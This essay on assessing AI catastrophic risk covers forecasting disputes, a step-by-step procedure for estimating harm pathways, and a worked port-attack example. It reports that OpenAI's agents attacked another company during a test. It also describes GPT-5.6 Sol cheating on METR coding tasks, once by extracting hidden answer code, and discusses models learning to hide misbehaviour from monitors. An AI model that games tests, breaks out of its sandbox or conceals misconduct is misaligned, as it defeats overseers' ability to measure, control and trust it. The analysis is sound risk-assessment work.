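Critics have said since GPT-2 that developers exaggerate danger to advertise their products' power. The motive is plausible, and developers write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and announce the results. But they also have a commercial reason to declare a model safe, since a high rating can delay its release and annoy paying users. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, which makes publicity alone a poor explanation for its rating, though the company may still have benefited from the attention. The published evidence is a better guide than motive to whether a rating was justified. OpenAI acknowledged that its evidence for ChatGPT agent was thin, but the evidence for Astra was strong.

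The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a deeper criticism in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of it. They think tests mislead because the skills that are easiest to measure are the least like real professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence of whether it can practise law. The gap between Zhang's results and those of the laboratory trial is the kind they describe.

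Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting numbers on catastrophic AI risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters give personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true danger may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. They also class a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals as speculative.

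This lack of grounding is a good reason to distrust confident figures, but they could be too low as well as too high. Without that grounding, a government that takes drastic action on a forecaster's 10% estimate is relying heavily on one person's judgement, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. They prefer measures that would help whether or not the catastrophic risk is real.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the essay greatly underestimates how fast AI will advance. It expects AI systems to be improving themselves within two to ten years, in a loop that ends with far more capable models. It also rejects classing some risks as speculative and giving them low priority.

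Part of the disagreement is about how carefully people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals and courts still rely mainly on simple statistical tools, because mistakes there can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive users set the pace. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, this came to at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project thinks hours are a poor measure, because a single session can have large effects. It has the stronger argument on dangerous capabilities, since one successful attacker is enough to cause a disaster, however slowly everyone else adopts the technology.

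The Hugging Face incident supports parts of both positions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that organisations would test an AI system in low-stakes settings before trusting it with anything important, and that a system which took instructions too literally would fail those tests. They also expected agents that single-mindedly pursue a score to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's agents did real damage to another company during just such a test. This favours the AI Futures Project, which had argued that the AI developers themselves are the users who matter most, partly because they face little regulation. But Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that people would shut down and redesign a system that misbehaved, and OpenAI did pause training and rebuild its safeguards. That response works as long as the damage from the first failure is small enough to repair.

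## How to consider more pathways to AI harm without overstating them

A pathway is a sequence of steps by which an AI system could lead to a specified harm. OpenAI missed one in July 2026, when its agents attacked another company during a test. A surprise like that is mainly a reason to look for more pathways. It is much weaker evidence about how likely each pathway is, though people may be tempted to treat all the others as more likely than before.

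An assessor can use the following procedure to consider more pathways to harm without inflating the estimates. Each step guards against a fault in one of the earlier cases.

1. Gather pathways from people who disagree in several directions. The organisers of Team B recruited only people who thought the agencies too complacent, so its conclusion was almost no evidence about the Soviet Union. A panel on AI needs members who think developers' tests exaggerate the danger as well as members who think the tests overlook something.
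2. List harmless explanations beside the harmful ones. Some analysts misjudged the purpose of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile because they considered only American bombers. A high score on an AI test may mean only that the model saw the answers in training.
3. Split each pathway into steps, and estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Before the Iraq war, specialists inferred that Iraq had chemical weapons partly from an informant's account of germ laboratories, without carrying forward the uncertainty of that account. This is layering.
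4. State in advance which results would lower the estimate. Team B treated the lack of any visible Soviet submarine detector as a reason to suspect a hidden one.
5. Compare the system with the tools people already have. Readers found text from the largest version of GPT-2 barely more credible than text from the next size down.
6. Report the best estimate and the worst case separately. Some analysts leaned towards the worst case on Iraq, and the estimate did not disclose this.
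7. Let decision-makers set the threshold for action. Cheney's rule gave officials a reason to describe a 1% threat as more likely than it was.
8. Withdraw discredited evidence, and revise every judgement that depended on it. The analyst who concluded that Curveball had lied said that he had to leave his post.
9. Record misses and false positives. Tetlock and Mellers could only guess at the accuracy of the intelligence agencies, because nobody had kept the scores.

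Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Listing rival explanations resembles the analysis of competing hypotheses, which did little to improve accuracy in experiments, so that step will probably lengthen the list without improving the probabilities. Training in probability did improve forecasts, which gives some support to the steps that require numbers.

### An invented example

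Suppose an assessor must judge whether a criminal group will use a new AI model to shut down a port's cargo systems for at least a week in the coming year. All the figures here are invented.

| Step | Best estimate | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| A group tries this, using the model | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| If so, the model produces a working attack | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| If so, the port's defenders fail to stop it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
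| If so, the port needs at least a week to recover | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All four steps | 3% | 27% |

The "if" in each row makes the figure conditional. The groups that try will probably be more skilled than the average criminal group, so the 0.4 has to be an estimate for them. An assessor who used a figure for criminal groups in general would make the port look safer than it is.

The assessor then arranges a test in which the model attacks a copy of the port's systems while defenders try to stop it. The pathway counts as real if all four steps would happen this year. Before the test, the assessor judges that the attack has a 60% chance of succeeding if the pathway is real and a 20% chance if it is not. A success is therefore three times as likely if the pathway is real, so it would raise the odds from 3:97 to 9:97, a probability of about 8.5%.

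A failure is 40% likely if the pathway is real and 80% likely if it is not, so it would halve the odds and lower the estimate to about 1.5%. The assessor expects a failure nearly four times in five. The estimates after the two possible results, weighted by how likely each result is, average 3%, the same as before the test. This is true of any honest test, so an assessor who expects the estimate to rise whatever happens is reasoning incorrectly.

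Now suppose that the shutdown would cause a loss of 100 and that a safeguard costing 2 would halve it. The safeguard is worth adopting when

p × 100 × 0.5 > 2

which means when p is above 4%. At 3% its expected benefit is 1.5, less than it costs. At 8.5% the benefit is 4.25. A success in the test therefore changes the decision. The port's managers set the 4% threshold when they valued the loss and the safeguard, and the assessor does not need to know it.

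A test of the model alone, with no defenders, could not have raised the estimate this far. If it proved that the model always produces a working attack, the probability of the second step would rise to 1, but the total would rise only to 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%. Many of the tests that developers run concern a single step, and a perfect score can remove doubt only about that step.

The pessimistic values give 27%, nine times the best estimate. Each of the four values may be defensible on its own. But suppose each step has a one in ten chance that its true value is as high as the pessimistic one. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all four are that high is one in 10,000. The errors may share a cause, such as a general underestimate of the model, which would make the worst case more likely. If a shared cause is likely, the assessor should say so.

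If the 27% has no label, readers will take it for the assessor's opinion. They would then pay up to 13 for a safeguard that is worth 1.5, and after a successful test they would believe the shutdown was more likely than not. The figure should carry a description such as "the result if every step goes as badly as the evidence allows". With that label, the port can use the figure to check whether it would survive such a year.

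### When the test changes and the model does not

American analysts seem to have mistaken an increase in satellite pictures of Iraqi sites for an increase in activity there. AI developers can make the same mistake because they keep improving their tests. Testers use "elicitation" to mean getting the best performance out of a model, for instance by writing better instructions, giving it more tools or allowing it more attempts.

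If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task, it has a 56% chance of passing when testers allow sixteen attempts and count any success. A chart that compares last year's model on one attempt with this year's on sixteen will show a steep rise in danger even if the two models are identical. Adding tests has a similar effect. If each of 20 tests has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the model has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once.

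Stronger elicitation is still worth doing, since a determined attacker will also make many attempts. If it reveals a new ability, the assessor should raise the estimate of the danger. But the older model may have had the same ability, in which case the danger has not grown. Testers can check by running the older model again under the new conditions.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the number of attempts. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, encountered this in June when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

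METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. By cheating it meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
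|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. A headline writer could use the lowest to describe the model as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, or the highest to say it can do nearly seven weeks of work alone. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and added that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Readers need to know the rule behind each figure to interpret it.

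How an assessor should score a model's cheating on a test depends on the pathway to harm. If the concern is that a model could do a software engineer's job without supervision, cheating should count as failure, because an employer wants the work done. If the concern is that a model will break out of a test and attack something else, cheating is evidence of the relevant skill and shouldn't be scored only as failure.

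METR fell back on the long-term trend and on other test results from OpenAI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. It did not think the model could fully automate AI research. This approach is sensible when a measurement fails, but a judgement based on a trend is a poor way to detect a sudden jump. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

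METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's open misconduct, and said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. This reasoning can be valid when there are three possibilities instead of two, even though it resembles Team B's argument about submarine detectors. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model misbehaves openly, a 30% chance that it behaves well and a 10% chance that it misbehaves and hides it. Suppose also that monitoring would find nothing one time in ten if the model misbehaved openly, and every time in the other two cases. If monitoring then finds nothing, the chance of hidden misbehaviour rises from 10% to 22%, but the chance of good behaviour also rises, from 30% to 65%.

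A clean record can justify more concern about concealment, as long as the assessor accepts that it is also evidence of good behaviour and can name another result that would distinguish the two. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot distinguish them, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. Without such access, the concern could last indefinitely whatever the model does.

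### Writing scenarios and mapping pathways

The 9/11 commissioners wanted to make imagination routine, and some researchers have proposed ways to do that for AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from an American terrorism insurance programme. The government sends insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in central Atlanta, and the insurers must estimate what they would lose.

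Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this repeatedly for AI. One group writes a scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do. The organisers add the result to a running estimate of the total risk, publish it and commission another scenario, so the estimate comes to include events that nobody had thought of before.

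The mathematics is simple at its core. If an event occurs λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ, the expected loss is λξ a year. An analyst who relies on history will think of the event only with some probability π, and so will understate the expected loss, on average, by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If an event happens on average once in 50 years and does 100 units of damage, the expected damage is 2 units a year. An analyst with a one in four chance of thinking of the event will, on average, leave out 1.5 of those 2 units.

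This formula measures the analyst's shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, which nobody can check against the truth. If the underwriters put λ ten times too high, the shortfall will look ten times larger. Carpenter and colleagues call this problem "hyperanxiety". They consider a regulator who will ban or delay an AI system once the expected loss passes a threshold. If both groups are too anxious, the exercise can cause a ban that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided. This is more likely in the first few rounds, when one frightening scenario has a large effect on the average.

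Their remedy is to keep the two groups apart, so that the underwriters can read an alarming story and still give it a very low frequency. This addresses the first fault in Team B's design, where the same people imagined the threat and judged it. But the mathematical case for the remedy assumes that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. The opposite seems at least as likely, since underwriters have the least experience of the largest disasters. Another difficulty is that people often find a detailed story easier to believe than a vague one, even though it is less likely because more things have to come true.

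Carpenter and colleagues present a formal model and a proposal that they have not yet tried out. The American insurance exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because it mainly collects figures for insurers' losses, not for the probability of the attack. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that even biased scenario writing improves an estimate if it adds new scenarios. New scenarios do make the list more complete, but they don't improve the estimate of total risk if the people who assess them overstate most of them.

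*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps pathways to harm without assigning probabilities to them. It takes six broad dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control, and breaks an example of each into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A flowchart of the steps between them shows where someone could intervene.

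Chin avoids the usual term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and some pathways do not have one. An assessor who began by looking for a malicious user might have missed the pathway that led to the Hugging Face attack. The maps are useful for the first and third steps of the procedure, but they cannot show which pathway deserves the most money. A neat flowchart may also look more convincing than the evidence for it. Chin says the aim is to map the pathways, not to quantify the risk.

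### Putting numbers on the pathways

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) did a real version of the port calculation to estimate how likely it is that one person, or a group of up to five, would start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The paper estimates six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would not stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

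Righetti put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year without further advances in AI. If future systems helped another 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also produced satisfactory plans for an attack, the estimate would rise to 1.0% a year, which means about 12,000 more expected deaths. This assumes that nobody adds safeguards. Quoting the 1.0% for a current model with safeguards in place would turn a conditional estimate into a prediction.

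Righetti's 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02 to 1.4% for the first estimate and 0.15 to 13% for the second, and they overlap. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is mild support, because they had seen Righetti's model and reasoning.

Such a model is most useful when researchers can use it to decide what to measure. Righetti defined the condition about science graduates as a trial result, and Hong and colleagues ran a similar trial. They found that AI gave novices no advantage in completing all the core tasks, which is hard to reconcile with an increase of ten percentage points. Their trial used a different virus and mostly undergraduates, so it is not conclusive, but on this evidence the models of mid-2025 had not met Righetti's condition.

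*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar approach to cyberattacks. It starts with the harm that attackers cause without AI and then estimates how much AI adds, which is the fifth step of the procedure. It represents the events that lead to harm as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The method also estimates how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty, so that researchers know which one to study next. Some of the estimates come from language models, and the study compares these with estimates by people. Both may be wrong even if they agree, since language models learn from what people write.

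The best evidence on whether experts can make such estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and later checks them. Its paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. This rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

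Most of the experts did not expect a model to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

The institute then recorded an error in the other direction. Before Hong and colleagues had their results, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them:

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
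|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People overestimated how much AI would help in this trial, after underestimating in the first survey how soon it would pass a demanding test. If the institute had responded to that first error by telling everyone to expect more from AI, their forecasts for the trial would have been even worse. The errors concern different abilities, answering hard questions and working in a laboratory, and only a separate record for each could have revealed the difference.

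Parry and colleagues also carried out the fourth step of the procedure. They asked in advance how various results would change people's estimates of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028. When they returned with the real result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small for such a surprising result, but most of the risk may have nothing to do with novices using AI. The question also covered accidental laboratory leaks, for example.

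The surveys also suggest that conditional forecasts may be a poor guide to what people believe once the condition is met. The experts in the first survey said that the risk would be 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. A model had done so by the time of the second survey, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because different people answered the second survey and it defined an outbreak slightly more broadly.

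Superforecasters did best in the second survey, but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which checked 38 forecasts made in 2022, they did about as well as the experts overall. A panel should probably include both, because the experts know how a pathway might work and the forecasters have more practice at estimating how likely it is.

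### Objections

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, and past forecasts of terrorism give their view some support. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No outcome could have proved that forecast wrong. A large set of forecasts can show whether events given a 50% chance happen about half the time, but there will never be enough AI catastrophes to check forecasts of them this way.

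The objection is strongest against the final figure. Some of the steps behind it are ordinary events that researchers can test, such as a novice growing cells or defenders noticing an intruder. But it also depends on steps that nobody can test, such as how many people would try. An assessor should therefore give a range and check whether the decision is the same throughout it. If the port's range runs from 0.5 to 2%, the safeguard is not worth its cost, and nobody needs a more exact number. If it runs from 1 to 10%, the managers should know that the estimate cannot settle the question.

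A developer who "cannot rule out" a danger is still judging how likely it is. They may have a 2% chance in mind, or 60%, and readers will supply their own figure. A rough number with an honest range at least lets readers see where they disagree.

Splitting pathways into steps can also make the total risk look too small, because the calculation includes only the listed pathways. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, used a route that OpenAI's tests did not cover. Righetti left out anthrax, state weapons programmes and larger terrorist groups, and described the result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk. Even a listed pathway can be incomplete, since a criminal group that fails against one port may try another.

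An assessor can add a line for unlisted pathways, based on the share of recent serious incidents that followed one. If three of the last ten did, the listed pathways probably account for about 70% of serious incidents. This method is crude and works only for harms that have already happened several times. Carpenter and colleagues have no estimate for what nobody has imagined, and warn that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident about the rest. There is no good solution for rare catastrophes. The assessor should state that the total covers only the listed pathways, and should not raise their estimates to make up for the missing ones.

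Asking for evidence can also delay action until it is too late. Developers released stronger models before Hong and colleagues could publish their results. A rule against acting without a laboratory trial would always leave the newest models untested.

The procedure contains no such rule. The port's managers would act at 4%, long before the shutdown was likely. If the possible loss were 200 instead of 100, they would act at 2%, so the original estimate of 3% would lead them to adopt the safeguard without waiting for the test. They can also save time by deciding beforehand what to do after each possible result. Some measures do not need an estimate. OpenAI could have isolated its test systems properly without knowing the chance that its agents would attack anyone, because the isolation was cheap compared with the damage.

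For more burdensome measures, a decision-maker can act at once and have the measure end on a set date unless someone renews it. American terrorism alerts have worked this way since 2011. An expiry date would also suit precautionary ratings of AI models, which developers have tended to carry over from one model to the next. To renew a rating, the developer would have to show what it had learned since the original decision.
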